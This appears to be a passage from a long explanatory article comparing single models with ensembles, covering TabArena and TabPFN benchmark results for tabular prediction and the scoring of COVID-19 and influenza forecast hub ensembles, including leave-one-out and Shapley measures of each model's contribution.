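| Model | Default Elo | Tuned Elo | Tuned and ensembled Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
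| CatBoost | 1,355 | 1,382 | 1,394 |
| LightGBM | 1,178 | 1,362 | 1,404 |
| XGBoost | 1,203 | 1,329 | 1,352 |
| RealMLP | 1,217 | 1,401 | 1,474 |

LightGBM again trails CatBoost after tuning and passes it after ensembling, though its final lead of 10 points is well within the margin of error of about 30. RealMLP gains 73 points from ensembling and CatBoost only 12, probably because differently tuned copies of CatBoost make nearly the same errors, while neural networks trained with different settings differ more, so averaging cancels more of their error.

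Because of these gaps, a paper can make a new model look stronger than it is without reporting anything false. A researcher who compares a tuned and ensembled RealMLP with a default LightGBM would report a lead of 296 points, but the lead is 70 points when both models get the same treatment.

### Validation with a single holdout set

Erickson and colleagues also tested validation that takes less compute, training each configuration once and choosing settings on a single held-out part of the training data. All the models did much worse this way than with eight copies, and the rankings shifted in favor of models that already ensemble internally.

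In *TabM*, Gorishniy, Kotelnikov and Babenko (2025) built one network that imitates 32 simple networks. The 32 share most of their weights, and TabM averages their predictions. On 46 datasets, averaging the predictions of 32 separately trained networks scored 0.96% better than one network, while TabM scored 2.15% better than one. The researchers found that TabM's 32 predictions are individually weak and overfitted, but that their average is strong.

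If every model is trained only once, TabM still averages 32 predictions while an ordinary network makes one. If a benchmark instead trains eight copies of each model and averages their predictions, the ordinary network also gets some of the benefit of averaging. The validation method can therefore affect whether a new model with built-in averaging appears to be an advance.

### Why ensemble weights do not follow the leaderboard

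Because TabArena stores each model's validation and test predictions, Erickson and colleagues could simulate an ensemble of all the models without retraining them. The ensemble was more accurate than every individual model and AutoGluon. The comparison with AutoGluon did not use equal compute, since AutoGluon had four hours per run while the benchmark's experiments took about 15 years of computing in total.

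The highest-weighted models in that ensemble were not always the highest-ranked. Erickson and colleagues think this is probably because greedy selection favors models that do better on validation data than on test data. This is a bias toward particular models, unlike the random noise that makes fitted weights unreliable in forecasting.

Luck in the validation scores can produce such a bias. In the first section's example, the luckiest of ten equally good baselines appeared to have an error of about 0.92 instead of 1.0. With 201 configurations it would be about 0.86. The effect is smaller for real configurations because they share the same validation rows, so their errors vary together. Greedy selection gives weight to lucky configurations, and a model whose score varies more between configurations has more of them. Models that stop training when their validation score stops improving also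 get validation scores that are slightly too good, whereas a pretrained model used with default settings doesn't get this advantage.

The example with A, B and C shows that the weights can also differ from the leaderboard ranking for a good reason. Comparing the ensemble's test scores with and without a model can show which of the two explanations applies, and this takes little compute with TabArena's stored predictions.

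Erickson and colleagues argue that researchers should look for models that work well in ensembles instead of disputing whether neural networks beat boosted trees, since both contribute to the best ensembles. Their standard for publication is much looser: they would accept any new model that beats the others on at least one dataset of TabArena-Lite, a reduced benchmark with one train-test split per dataset. With dozens of methods and one split, some method will come first on a given dataset partly by luck. Using the stored predictions to compare ensembles with and without the new model would be a better standard and would fit their argument more closely.

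### TabPFN, a single model against the ensemble

TabPFN is a foundation model for tables, developed by the company Prior Labs and researchers at the University of Freiburg. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. The user does not train it, but gives it the labelled rows and the new rows together, and it outputs predictions for the new rows in one forward pass.

TabPFN does all its training beforehand, on artificial tables. To make each table, a program picks a size, draws a random network of causes and effects, passes random noise through it, and uses some of the resulting variables as columns and one as the target. After training on enough of these tables, the model can infer the pattern in a table it has never seen. Pretraining on artificial data also means TabPFN cannot have memorized the benchmark's test answers, a problem that affects time-series models.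 Developers can still choose between versions of the model by their benchmark scores, which is a weaker form of leakage.

Hollmann and colleagues published TabPFN v2 in *Nature* in January 2025. They reported that, on classification tables of up to 10,000 rows, it beat an ensemble of the strongest baselines in 2.8 seconds, even though the baselines were tuned for four hours.

TabArena's results support part of this claim. On the 33 datasets within its size limits, TabPFN v2 was far ahead of the other models, and its tuned and ensembled version beat AutoGluon 1.3. Erickson and colleagues present this as confirming the *Nature* result. But the version that beat AutoGluon combined many TabPFN configurations, so the result does not confirm that a single run of a few seconds is enough.

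AutoGluon's developers responded by adding foundation models to the ensemble. They report that the top setting of version 1.4 gained 290 Elo points over version 1.3, and that version 1.5 added another 60 and trained in half the time.

Prior Labs released its next major version in May 2026 with the report *TabPFN-3* (2026). The abstract makes claims about both TabPFN-3, a downloadable model that predicts without any tuning, and TabPFN-3-Plus (Thinking), a paid service that uses more computation on each table. Prior Labs says the service uses no model other than TabPFN, but has not published how the extra computation works.

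The downloadable model beat every other single model on TabArena, including the tuned and ensembled ones. It won 56% of its pairings with AutoGluon 1.5, which ran for four hours in its strongest setting, "extreme". The Thinking version won 69% and was more than 100 Elo points ahead of AutoGluon, and it took less than a tenth as long to run.

The 56% is close to a draw, and the results are also close in other comparisons. On one split per dataset, AutoGluon's *Version 1.6.0* release notes put AutoGluon 1.5 at 1,638 and TabPFN-3 at 1,632. *TabFM* (2026), Google's report on its tabular foundation model, puts AutoGluon ahead on the 38 classification datasets, by 1,670 to 1,642. So only the Thinking version clearly beat the ensemble.

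Even the downloadable model combines eight predictions by default, each made from a version of the table with its rows and columns rearranged and its values transformed in a different way. The later TabPFN-3.5-Fast scored 1,703 with one such prediction per row and 1,780 with its default of four.

### Whether the rival already contained TabPFN

A win over an ensemble should be interpreted differently if the ensemble already contains a version of the winning model. The *TabPFN-3* report compares TabPFN-3 with AutoGluon 1.5 extreme, which it describes as an ensemble that includes TabPFN v2, by then more than a year old. The ensemble did not include the newer RealTabPFN-2.5, then the strongest single model on TabArena. According to AutoGluon's *Version 1.5.0* release notes, the extreme setting uses only models whose licenses allow commercial use, and RealTabPFN-2.5 has no such license.

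AutoGluon 1.6 has an "extreme" setting, led by the foundation models Nori, TabICLv2 and TabDPT-Turbo and a version of LightGBM with extra preprocessing, and a "noncommercial" setting that adds TabPFN-3 to the same models. On Prior Labs' leaderboard, TabPFN-3 alone scored 1,631, the extreme ensemble scored 1,737, and the ensemble with TabPFN-3 scored 1,786. Adding TabPFN-3 therefore improved the ensemble by 49 points, even though TabPFN-3 alone scored 106 points lower than the ensemble. Epidemiologists measure this kind of marginal contribution in their forecasts. According to AutoGluon's own notes, the gain was 76 points on one split per dataset.

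Prior Labs then released TabPFN-3.5 in September 2026. It scored 1,866 without Thinking, 80 points ahead of the ensemble that contained TabPFN-3. This result is stronger than its predecessor's because the default model beat an up-to-date ensemble. The two scores' margins of error overlap, so the size of the lead is uncertain. The leaderboard has no version of AutoGluon that contains TabPFN-3.5, so it doesn't show whether the new model would improve the ensemble or make it unnecessary.

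Other developers' models have also overtaken the ensembles. Google's TabFM won 72.1% of its pairings with AutoGluon 1.5 extreme, though AutoGluon 1.6 noncommercial has since matched TabFM. *TabAbax* (2026), a November report on another tabular model, includes a leaderboard of 99 methods. Kumo-Tabular with default settings scored 1,957 on it, compared with 1,742 for EXAONE-Tabular. In September EXAONE-Tabular was about level with AutoGluon 1.6 extreme, so Kumo-Tabular would probably beat that ensemble.

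Elo scores from different reports aren't exactly comparable, because a method's rating depends on which other methods are in the table. AutoGluon 1.5 extreme had 1,736 points in its own release notes. With the same accuracy, it had 1,638 in the next version's release notes, which used newer competing methods and fewer splits. A paper that compares a new model's rating with an ensemble's rating from an older report could therefore show a false gain or loss of about 100 points.

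Single models do not lead on every kind of table. TabArena covers only tables where a random split is realistic. *TabPFN-3.5* includes results from BeyondArena, which also has tables whose test rows come from a later time than the training rows or from a group not seen in training, such as a new hospital. On this benchmark, tuned and ensembled neural networks still lead on the time-ordered, grouped and large datasets. Prior Labs adds that dataset size is confounded with time ordering and grouping, and that TabPFN-3.5 matches the best baselines on time-ordered and grouped tables of up to 100,000 rows.

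### The same people on both sides

The teams behind TabArena, AutoGluon and TabPFN overlap heavily. Erickson and colleagues disclosed in 2025 that two of TabArena's seven authors, Lennart Purucker and Frank Hutter, also co-authored TabPFN v2, and that Hutter was affiliated with Prior Labs. Three of the seven, Nick Erickson, Purucker and Prateek Desai, were AutoGluon developers. Another, David Holzmüller, co-authored RealMLP and TabICL, two of the competing models.

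The overlap has grown since. The contributors to TabPFN-3.5 include five of TabArena's seven authors: Erickson, Purucker, Hutter, David Salinas and Andrej Tschalzev. Prior Labs now helps fund AutoGluon, whose maintainers work at Amazon and Prior Labs.

This does not show that the results are wrong, and outsiders can check them because TabArena publishes its code, predictions and reasons for including or excluding each dataset. The benchmark has also ranked competitors' models above the maintainers' own. However, people who know the datasets closely have an advantage when they design a model or an ensemble for them, even without using any test answers. Evaluating the models on new datasets that none of the developers had seen would test for this advantage.

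Prior Labs lets anyone evaluate TabPFN-3.5 internally, but its free license forbids "competitive benchmarking for procurement decisions". A company that wants to compare the model with AutoGluon before buying needs a commercial agreement.

### Six foundation models that make similar errors

AutoGluon mixes foundation models with boosted trees. Tanna and colleagues combined only foundation models. They tested six ways of combining six models, including two versions each of TabPFN and TabICL, on 153 classification datasets.

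The best ensemble used cascade stacking, which feeds the six models' predictions and the original columns back into the same six models for a second round, then merges all the predictions by greedy selection. The ensemble's average accuracy was 0.18 percentage points higher than that of TabICLv2, its best single member, but it took 253 times as much computing time (178.5 seconds per dataset against 0.7).

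| Method | Accuracy | Seconds per dataset | Compared with TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade stacking | 0.882 | 178.5 | Significantly better |
| Greedy selection | 0.881 | 6.7 | No clear difference |
| Stacking with logistic regression | 0.880 | 6.6 | No clear difference |
| Weights from validation scores | 0.879 | 6.6 | Significantly worse |
| Equal weights after adjusting each model's confidence | 0.879 | 6.6 | Significantly worse |
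| Three runs of each model with different random seeds | 0.879 | 75.7 | Significantly worse |
| TabICLv2 alone | 0.881 | 0.7 | – |

The evidence for the gain is weak. Comparing cascade stacking with TabICLv2 gave a p-value of 0.008, but Tanna and colleagues made six such comparisons. Multiplying by six, a common correction, raises the p-value to 0.048. Their stricter test of all 12 methods together found no significant difference between cascade stacking and TabICLv2.

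Tanna and colleagues attribute the small gains to a lack of diversity. They measured this with the Q-statistic, which compares two models case by case. Let a be the number of cases that both get right, d the number that both get wrong, and b and c the numbers that only one or only the other gets right. Then

Q = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc)

Q is 0 if two models' errors are independent and 1 if one model errs only where the other does. The average Q over all pairs of the six models was 0.961.

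Q can be close to 1 even when two models make many different errors, so that number doesn't mean the models are almost identical. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 cases wrong and share 66 of those errors. Then a is 866, b and c are 34 each, d is 66, and Q is 0.96, although about a third of each model's errors are on cases that the other gets right. The study also measured Cohen's kappa, which adjusts the rate of agreement for chance. Its average was 0.856, which in the same example would mean about 87 shared errors instead of 66. The two averages don't fit the same example because each is taken over many datasets with different error rates. Both show strong overlap, and kappa gives a better idea of how little is left to gain.

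If all the models give the same wrong answer on a case, any weighted average of them gives that answer too. Tanna and colleagues use this to prove that an ensemble's accuracy can differ from a member's by at most the share of cases on which the members disagree.

Similar errors may not fully explain why three ensembles did worse than the best member. All three gave the six models equal or nearly equal weights. Weighting in proportion to accuracy gives TabICLv2 about 16.8% of the weight and the weakest model, which scored only 0.848, 16.2%. The three ensembles that kept up with the best member fitted their weights or merging rules on validation data, so they could ignore the weakest model. It would have been useful to also test an average of the best five models.

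TabICLv2 was also the best member in hindsight. The median member's accuracy was about 0.876, so a user who picked a foundation model without knowing the results would probably have gained about half a percentage point by using greedy selection instead. Picking a model is hard because the best one varied by dataset. TabPFN-2.5 came first on about 52 datasets and TabICLv2 on about 46, and on 24% of the datasets the best and worst models were more than five percentage points apart. Cascade stacking beat the per-task oracle on 42 of the 153 datasets and lost to it on 75.

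The result also depends on the metric. Log-loss measures the quality of the predicted probabilities and heavily penalizes confident wrong answers. No ensemble had a lower average log-loss than TabICLv2. Stacking with logistic regression was among the better ensembles on accuracy but had the worst log-loss rank of the six, because it made the probabilities too extreme. However, greedy selection picked its members by validation accuracy, so it was not optimized for log-loss.

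Tanna and colleagues acknowledge that their pool had no boosted trees, so their study didn't test whether models of a different kind would have added more. AutoGluon's results suggest that they might have. On Prior Labs' leaderboard, AutoGluon 1.6 extreme was 172 Elo points ahead of TabICLv2, one of its main members. But Elo and accuracy are hard to compare. Cascade stacking beat TabICLv2 on 70 datasets, tied on 41 and lost on 42, which is equivalent to a lead of about 65 Elo points from an accuracy gain of only 0.18 points. Small but consistent gains can therefore produce a large Elo lead, and they may account for some of AutoGluon's 172 points.

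### Comparing at equal cost

The main objection to using ensembles as baselines is that every member has to be maintained and run. A single model that is slightly less accurate but needs 1/250 of the compute can be the more useful advance, and a table that ranks methods only by accuracy would not show this.

The objection is a good reason to report compute, but it doesn't justify leaving out the ensemble. Researchers can compare the methods at equal compute by giving the single model the ensemble's budget or limiting the ensemble to the single model's. The times below, from *TabPFN-3.5*, are medians per 1,000 rows.

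| Method | Elo | Seconds to train | Seconds to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5-Thinking | 1,910 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,866 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| AutoGluon 1.6 noncommercial | 1,786 | 14.5 | 0.8 |
| TabPFN-3.5-Fast | 1,780 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| TabFM | 1,780 | 17.1 | 7.0 |
| AutoGluon 1.6 extreme | 1,737 | 11.6 | 0.6 |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,631 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| RealMLP, tuned and ensembled | 1,474 | 2,951 | 12.0 |
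| CatBoost, tuned and ensembled | 1,394 | 1,346 | 0.3 |

TabPFN-3.5 is more accurate than both AutoGluon ensembles and several times faster, so it is the better choice at any time limit the table covers. TabPFN-3 is much faster than AutoGluon extreme but much less accurate, so the better choice depends on how much time the user has. An ensemble can also be the faster option. AutoGluon noncommercial has about the same Elo as TabFM, but it trains slightly faster and predicts more than eight times faster.

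Training time and prediction time also need separate columns, because ensembling affects them differently. Tuning a model by trying 200 configurations already produces the members of its post-hoc ensemble, so ensembling adds almost nothing to the training time. But predictions take longer, because several configurations have to run instead of one. For the four models in the earlier table, ensembling made prediction between 5 and 18 times slower. That would not matter to a hospital that scores a few hundred patients a day, but a website that has to respond within milliseconds might be unable to use the ensemble.

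The 253-fold figure from the six-model study matters little for a table that someone analyzes once a month, because three minutes per dataset is then a trivial amount of time. Greedy selection took about as long as running the six models once, roughly ten times as long as TabICLv2 alone. The study did not report how TabICLv2 would perform with ten times the computation, for example with tuning or averaging over more runs, so it has no equal-compute comparison for the single model.

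Even the measured seconds are not fully comparable. Prior Labs retimed several foundation models after removing overheads from the software that runs them, but kept TabArena's original timings for the boosted trees and neural networks. In the other direction, the protocol counts the time for eight training copies that foundation models don't need, while AutoGluon and the Thinking version run once. TabArena ran most of the boosted-tree experiments on CPUs and the foundation models on GPUs, which cost more per hour, so the gap would be narrower in price than in seconds. Neither measure includes pretraining, which for TabPFN-3 covered more than 8 trillion tokens. Its users don't pay for that separately, but a research group developing a rival foundation model has to pay for its own pretraining.

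## The COVID-19 Forecast Hub: measuring what a model adds to an ensemble

TabArena's stored predictions let anyone score an ensemble with and without a given model, but the test answers already existed when developers built those models. Epidemic forecasters make and store their predictions before the outcomes are known. Research teams in the US submit forecasts of flu and COVID-19 every week, and public health researchers combine them into an ensemble, then score the forecasts and the ensemble once the real numbers arrive. Researchers have used the stored forecasts to measure how much each model adds to the ensemble.

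### How a forecast hub works

A forecast hub is a central store to which many teams submit predictions of the same quantities in the same format. Hubs became popular because teams used to predict different outcomes and score themselves in different ways, so officials could not tell which model to trust (Kerr, Borchering and colleagues, 2025, *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse*).

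The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) started one of the first such efforts, the FluSight flu challenge, in 2013. In April 2020 the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. By May 2022 it had collected over 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

A team might forecast the number of COVID-19 deaths each state would report in each of the next four weeks. For each number, it gave 23 quantiles, from 0.01 to 0.99. A 0.975 quantile of 500 means the team sees a 97.5% chance of at most 500 deaths. Pairs of quantiles form intervals, such as 0.25 and 0.75 for the 50% interval and 0.025 and 0.975 for the 95% interval.

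The hub merged these forecasts one quantile at a time. If three models put a state's 0.975 quantile at 90, 100 and 500 deaths, the mean is 230 and the median is 100. The hub used the mean until late July 2020 and the median after that, weighting all models equally. According to the hub's description of its methods, it switched in November 2021 to a learned ensemble for deaths, a weighted median of the ten models with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks.

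### The weighted interval score

Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explained how to score forecasts of this kind. Earlier challenges had used a score that needs a complete probability distribution, which 23 quantiles do not provide. Their alternative starts from a single interval with lower end l and upper end u that should contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α:

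interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) · (distance by which y falls outside the interval)

The first part penalizes wide intervals and the second penalizes misses. A miss costs more for an interval that the team was surer of, because α is then smaller. The weighted interval score (WIS) combines K such intervals with the median m:

WIS = [½ · |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) · interval scoreₖ] / (K + ½)

Suppose a forecast has a median of 50 deaths, a 50% interval of 40 to 60 and a 95% interval of 20 to 90, and the true number is 30. The 50% interval scores 20 + 4 · 10 = 60, and the 95% interval scores only its width, 70, because it contains the outcome. The WIS is (0.5 · 20 + 0.25 · 60 + 0.025 · 70)/2.5 = 10.7. If the team had put all its quantiles at 50, the WIS would be 20, which is the absolute error. The WIS is in the same units as the data, here deaths, and teams score better when they represent their uncertainty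 accurately.

WIS is also a proper score, so a team gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes. As with squared error, an average of quantiles always scores at least as well as its members do on average, but the hub gave up that guarantee when it switched to the median. If two of three models are 10 too high and the third is exactly right, the median is 10 too high, while the models' mean error is 6.7.

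### How far the ensembles led

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored death forecasts from April 2020 to October 2021, before the hub began to weight its members. They compared 28 models, including the hub's ensemble and its naive forecast, which repeats last week's number. They divided each model's error by the naive forecast's and adjusted the result for how hard the model's forecasts were, since teams skipped different weeks and states.

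The ensemble narrowly beat the best single model, UMass-MechBayes. Its absolute error was about 1.5% lower (0.66 of the naive forecast's, compared with 0.67 for UMass-MechBayes), and its WIS was about 3% lower (0.61 compared with 0.63).

UMass-MechBayes was identified as the best single baseline only after the results were known. The median model had an absolute error of 0.87 and a WIS of about 0.89, and the ensemble's scores were 24% and 31% lower. An official choosing a model in spring 2020 had no record of past performance to go by, so the median model is a better guide to the accuracy that official would have got.

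The ensemble was also consistent. It was the only model that ranked in the top half more than 75% of the time, and the only one that beat the naive forecast in all 55 states, territories and other locations. It made the single best forecast of a given number less often than any other model, as one would expect of a median. Models generally forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling, and combining them did not remove that bias.

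Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, found that FluSight's ensemble ranked second in 2021–22 and fifth in 2022–23. In the first season, its relative WIS was 0.82, against 0.74 for the best model, Carnegie Mellon's CMU-TimeSeries. The gap was large in the second season, when the best model, MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH, had a relative WIS of 0.61, 21% lower than the ensemble's 0.77.

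An ensemble that comes fifth can still be the right choice if nobody knows beforehand which models will come first to fourth. A different model came first in each of the four seasons from 2021–22 to 2024–25. MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH came first in 2022–23, but few people would have picked it beforehand, because its relative WIS in 2021–22 was 1.02, slightly worse than repeating last week's number. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* reports that UMass-flusion was the only one of 28 models to beat the ensemble that season. In 2024–25, PSI-PROF had the best WIS, with 128.6 against the ensemble's 140.8, according to Delphi's *season summary 2025*.

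CMU-TimeSeries is the main exception. It beat the ensemble in 2021–22 and 2022–23 and was marginally ahead of it in 2024–25, by which time it was itself a weighted combination of several models. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed ten flu seasons and found that the FluSight ensemble was among the top performers every year, while no type of model was consistently best.

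### Weighting teams by their recent record

One way to try to improve an ensemble is to give more weight to teams that have done well recently. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza*, tested this on three flu seasons. They built six learned ensembles that weighted each model by its WIS over the previous 2, 4 or 6 weeks, combined the forecasts with a weighted mean or median, and capped each model's weight at 30%.

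In every season, at least one of the six ensembles beat the plain median, by 3% to 20% on national totals and by 4% to 13% on states and territories, but the best one changed each season. The median with a 6-week window had 9% less error than the plain median on national totals in 2023–24 and 8% more the next season. On national totals in 2022–23, the three weighted means had 2.3 to 3.6 times the plain median's error.

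Frutos and colleagues conclude that the plain median may remain the better choice until one trained method proves consistent. That seems right for national totals. Their results for states and territories are more favorable to training, because both versions with a 2-week window beat the plain median in all three seasons, though by only 2% to 4% in the last two. But choosing that window relies on hindsight, so the next few seasons will be a fairer test of it.

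### Removing one model at a time

The rankings so far describe how good each model is alone. Kim, Ray and Reich (2024), in *Beyond forecast leaderboards*, measure what each one adds to the others. Their first measure, leave-one-model-out, takes the ensemble of all n models, removes model i, and compares the errors:

contribution of i = error of the ensemble without i − error of the ensemble with i

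A positive number means that the model helps. The error can be squared error, WIS or another score.

In one case from a simulation by Kim and colleagues, the truth is 0 and three models predict −1, −0.5 and +1. The ensemble's prediction is their average, −0.167, which has a squared error of 0.028. Removing the third model changes the average to −0.75 and raises the squared error to 0.563. Removing the second model, the most accurate of the three, lowers the squared error to 0 because the other two predictions cancel exactly.

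The first and third models have errors of the same size, but the third contributes 0.535 and the first only 0.035, because no other model errs in the same direction as the third. Kim and colleagues show that three things determine any model's contribution under squared error. The contribution falls as the model's own error grows, falls if that error tends to be in the same direction as the other models' errors, and rises if the other models make similar errors to each other.

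A model can be much less accurate than the others in an ensemble and still improve it. Suppose an ensemble is the mean of n models. If the average of the other models has an error of M, adding a model with error e changes the ensemble's error from M to M + (e − M)/n. This is an improvement whenever e lies between M and −(2n − 1) · M. For example, if nine models forecast 10 deaths too few on average, adding a tenth that forecasts 150 too many changes the ensemble's error from 10 too few to 6 too many.

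Kim and colleagues found such a case in nine models' four-week-ahead forecasts of deaths in Massachusetts in the week ending December 25, 2021. The least accurate model, CovidAnalytics-DELPHI (no relation to Carnegie Mellon's Delphi group), had a WIS of 123.4, compared with 20.4 for one of the better models. But it was the only model whose forecast was too high, and it contributed more to the ensemble than any other.

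Errors in uncertainty can offset each other in the same way. In another simulation, two models were centered on the right value but too confident, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.7 when the true one was 1. Adding a third model that was far too cautious, with a standard deviation of 1.8, would give the average exactly the right spread. The third model was the most valuable member when its standard deviation was anywhere from 0.7 to about 2.4.

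### Averaging over every possible ensemble

Leave-one-model-out depends on a single comparison, in which all the other models are present. The second measure also covers smaller ensembles. It adapts the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings according to what each member adds to every possible subgroup. Write E(S) for the error of an ensemble made from a set S of s models. The contribution of model i is a weighted sum over every set S that does not include i:

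Σ [s!(n − s − 1)! / ((n − 1)!(n − 1))] · [E(S) − E(S plus i)]

With these weights, the formula averages the model's contributions to ensembles of each size, then averages those results over the sizes. Shapley's original formula also includes the contribution from joining an empty group, which Kim and colleagues leave out because an ensemble of no models has no forecast to score. The table applies the formula to the example.

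| Model | Forecast (truth 0) | Squared error alone | Gain from joining a single model, average of two cases | Gain from joining both others (leave-one-out) | Average over all subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1 | 1.00 | 0.344 | 0.035 | 0.189 |
| Second | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.688 | −0.028 | 0.330 |
| Third | +1 | 1.00 | 0.594 | 0.535 | 0.564 |

The second model goes from last place to second. Adding it helps when the ensemble contains only one of the other models, and hurts only when both are already included. Leave-one-out is more useful for deciding whether to keep a model in an existing ensemble. The average over subsets better describes how useful a model would be if the ensemble's membership might change.

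### Ten models over 109 weeks

Kim and colleagues applied both measures to the hub's death forecasts for the 50 states from November 2020 to November 2022, one to four weeks ahead. Of 56 individual models, they kept the ten that had submitted over 90% of the 21,800 possible forecasts, and combined them by averaging quantiles with equal weights. In the main analysis, they gave each missing forecast the worst score for that state, week and horizon. The last column of the table shows the results when missing forecasts are skipped instead.

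| Model | WIS | Average over all subsets | Leave-one-out | Leave-one-out, missing forecasts skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPagano-RtDriven | 40.2 | 2.81 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Karlen-pypm | 41.2 | 3.11 | 0.92 | 1.54 |
| GT-DeepCOVID | 42.8 | 1.87 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| MOBS-GLEAM_COVID | 45.8 | 1.06 | −0.21 | 0.10 |
| CU-select | 47.3 | 1.64 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| RobertWalraven-ESG | 49.8 | 0.94 | −0.09 | 0.12 |
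| USC-SI_kJalpha | 51.7 | 1.23 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Naive forecast | 52.1 | 0.10 | −0.62 | −0.62 |
| UCSD_NEU-DeepGLEAM | 52.6 | −0.13 | −0.70 | −0.46 |
| PSI-DRAFT | 71.7 | −1.94 | −1.00 | −0.31 |

More accurate models mostly contribute more to the ensemble. The two most accurate models contribute the most, and the three least accurate contribute the least. The Massachusetts week, when the worst model contributed the most, was therefore unusual. Over two years, a model that is often far off will usually make the ensemble worse on balance.

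The middle of the ranking changes more. USC-SI_kJalpha has 13% more error than MOBS-GLEAM_COVID but contributes more on both measures. The two teams missed similar shares of their forecasts, so the way missing forecasts are handled does not explain this. USC-SI_kJalpha probably makes errors that the others don't. Karlen-pypm also contributes more than BPagano-RtDriven, despite its slightly higher WIS and the penalty for its missing forecasts.

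Five of the ten models made the full ensemble worse, but only two have a negative average contribution over all subsets. A typical model therefore helps a small ensemble and does little for one that already has nine members. Even removing the most valuable member would raise the ensemble's WIS by only 0.92, about 2% of the best single model's score.

A model with a negative leave-one-out score makes the ensemble worse when it gets the same weight as the others, but it could still help at a smaller weight. With squared errors, giving a tenth model a weight of 1/10 lowers the error only if its best weight is above 1/20, so an encompassing test could find useful information in a model that leave-one-out rejects. The scores also can't be added together, because each one assumes that the other nine models stay. A hub therefore could not safely delete all five models with negative scores at once.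 In the three-model example, the first two models each have small scores, but removing both raises the error from 0.028 to 1.

### How much the scores depend on choices

The handling of missing forecasts has the largest effect. When Kim and colleagues skipped them instead of assigning the worst score, the number of models that hurt the ensemble fell from five to three, and BPagano-RtDriven dropped from first to third in accuracy. Its scores did not change, because it had submitted every forecast, but its rivals were no longer penalized for the forecasts they missed. Kim and colleagues say that the alternatives show similar patterns, which is fair for the correlation between accuracy and contribution but less fair for a team that wants to know whether its own model helps.

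Skipping missing forecasts lets a team improve its score by sitting out difficult weeks. Assigning the average score is a compromise, and in this dataset it gave contributions the same signs as skipping did. No treatment is right for every purpose, so anyone who publishes contributions should also state how they handled missing forecasts.

The scores can also be unstable for other reasons. The nine leave-one-out scores for Massachusetts had a variance of 0.03 on one date in 2021 and 387 on another, so a few weeks with extreme scores can dominate a year's average. Scores from small subsets are especially erratic, which affects the average over all subsets more than leave-one-out. Averaging over all subsets also takes far more computing, since ten models form about a thousand ensembles and the 41 submitted in a typical week of 2021 form about two trillion.

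All these results come from a plain mean of quantiles, but the hub itself used a median for most of the period. A median largely ignores how far out an extreme forecast is, so a model like CovidAnalytics-DELPHI would contribute differently to a median ensemble.

A model's score also depends on which other models are in the pool. Suppose a fourth team enters the three-model example with the same forecast as the third, +1. The average is now 0.125 and has a squared error of 0.016. Removing either copy raises the error only to 0.028, so the third model's contribution falls from 0.535 to 0.012, although its forecast has not changed. Two good models that resemble each other can both score near zero even if removing both would greatly increase the ensemble's error, so a near-zero score is weak evidence against a model when the pool contains a similar one.

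### How similar the hub's models were

Correlated errors are common among models, and the copies in that example are an extreme case. Dudley and Eisenberg (2026), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, measured error correlations among models that forecast weekly COVID-19 cases for the hub between July 2020 and December 2022. The average correlation between two models was about 0.60. When they grouped similar models together, the average within clusters was 0.82 with three clusters and 0.91 with four. Many pairs were above 0.95.

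Correlations within clusters are high partly by design, because a clustering program groups highly correlated models, and splitting the models more finely raises the average further. The correlations were also measured over different periods for different pairs of models, which produced some odd combinations. One model's errors correlated positively with those of a second and negatively with those of a third, although the second and third were strongly correlated with each other. Still, dozens of teams were submitting only a few distinct kinds of forecast. When Dudley and Eisenberg relaxed their entry rules to admit 58 models and allowed 20 clusters, the first cluster had 14 models with an average correlation of 0.86.

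Correlation of this size explains why the ensemble's lead was modest. If 28 models were unbiased and had independent errors, averaging them would divide the error variance by 28 and the typical error by the square root of 28, about 5.3. If each model had a relative error of 0.95, barely better than the naive forecast, the ensemble would have a relative error of about 0.18. With a correlation of 0.60 between the models' errors, it would be 0.74. In their version of the independent-error calculation, Dudley and Eisenberg divide the error itself by 28, which makes the ideal ensemble look much better than it would be.

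The formula can also be used to estimate the correlation from the ensemble's error. The real ensemble's point error was 0.76 times the median model's. For 28 equally good, unbiased models, this implies a correlation of about 0.56, close to the measured 0.60. The agreement is partly luck, since the correlations come from case forecasts and the errors from death forecasts, and the real models were neither unbiased nor equally good.

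Dudley and Eisenberg blame the way teams build models. Most teams use similar methods, train on the same counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths, and tune for their own model's accuracy because leaderboards reward it. Dudley and Eisenberg want modelers to seek out new data and different assumptions, and they suggest penalizing models during training for making the same errors as the ensemble. Under their proposal, hubs would publish how much each model improves the ensemble, along with error correlations, and ensemble builders would weight models by both accuracy and independence. A model would still have to beat the naive forecast to count.

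Some of the correlation would remain after all of this. Every model is compared with the same observed number, so anything unpredictable that affects that number, such as a new variant or a late batch of reports, becomes part of every model's error. If this shared part made up half of each model's error variance, the correlation would be 0.5 even if the models had nothing else in common. Independent errors are therefore unattainable, and the gap between an ensemble with independent errors and the real one overstates what more diversity could achieve.

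Weighting models by independence also requires reliable estimates of the correlations between them. Ten models have 45 pairwise correlations to estimate, and 28 models have 378. Frutos and colleagues had only two to six weeks of recent scores to train on, and even their simpler weights were erratic.

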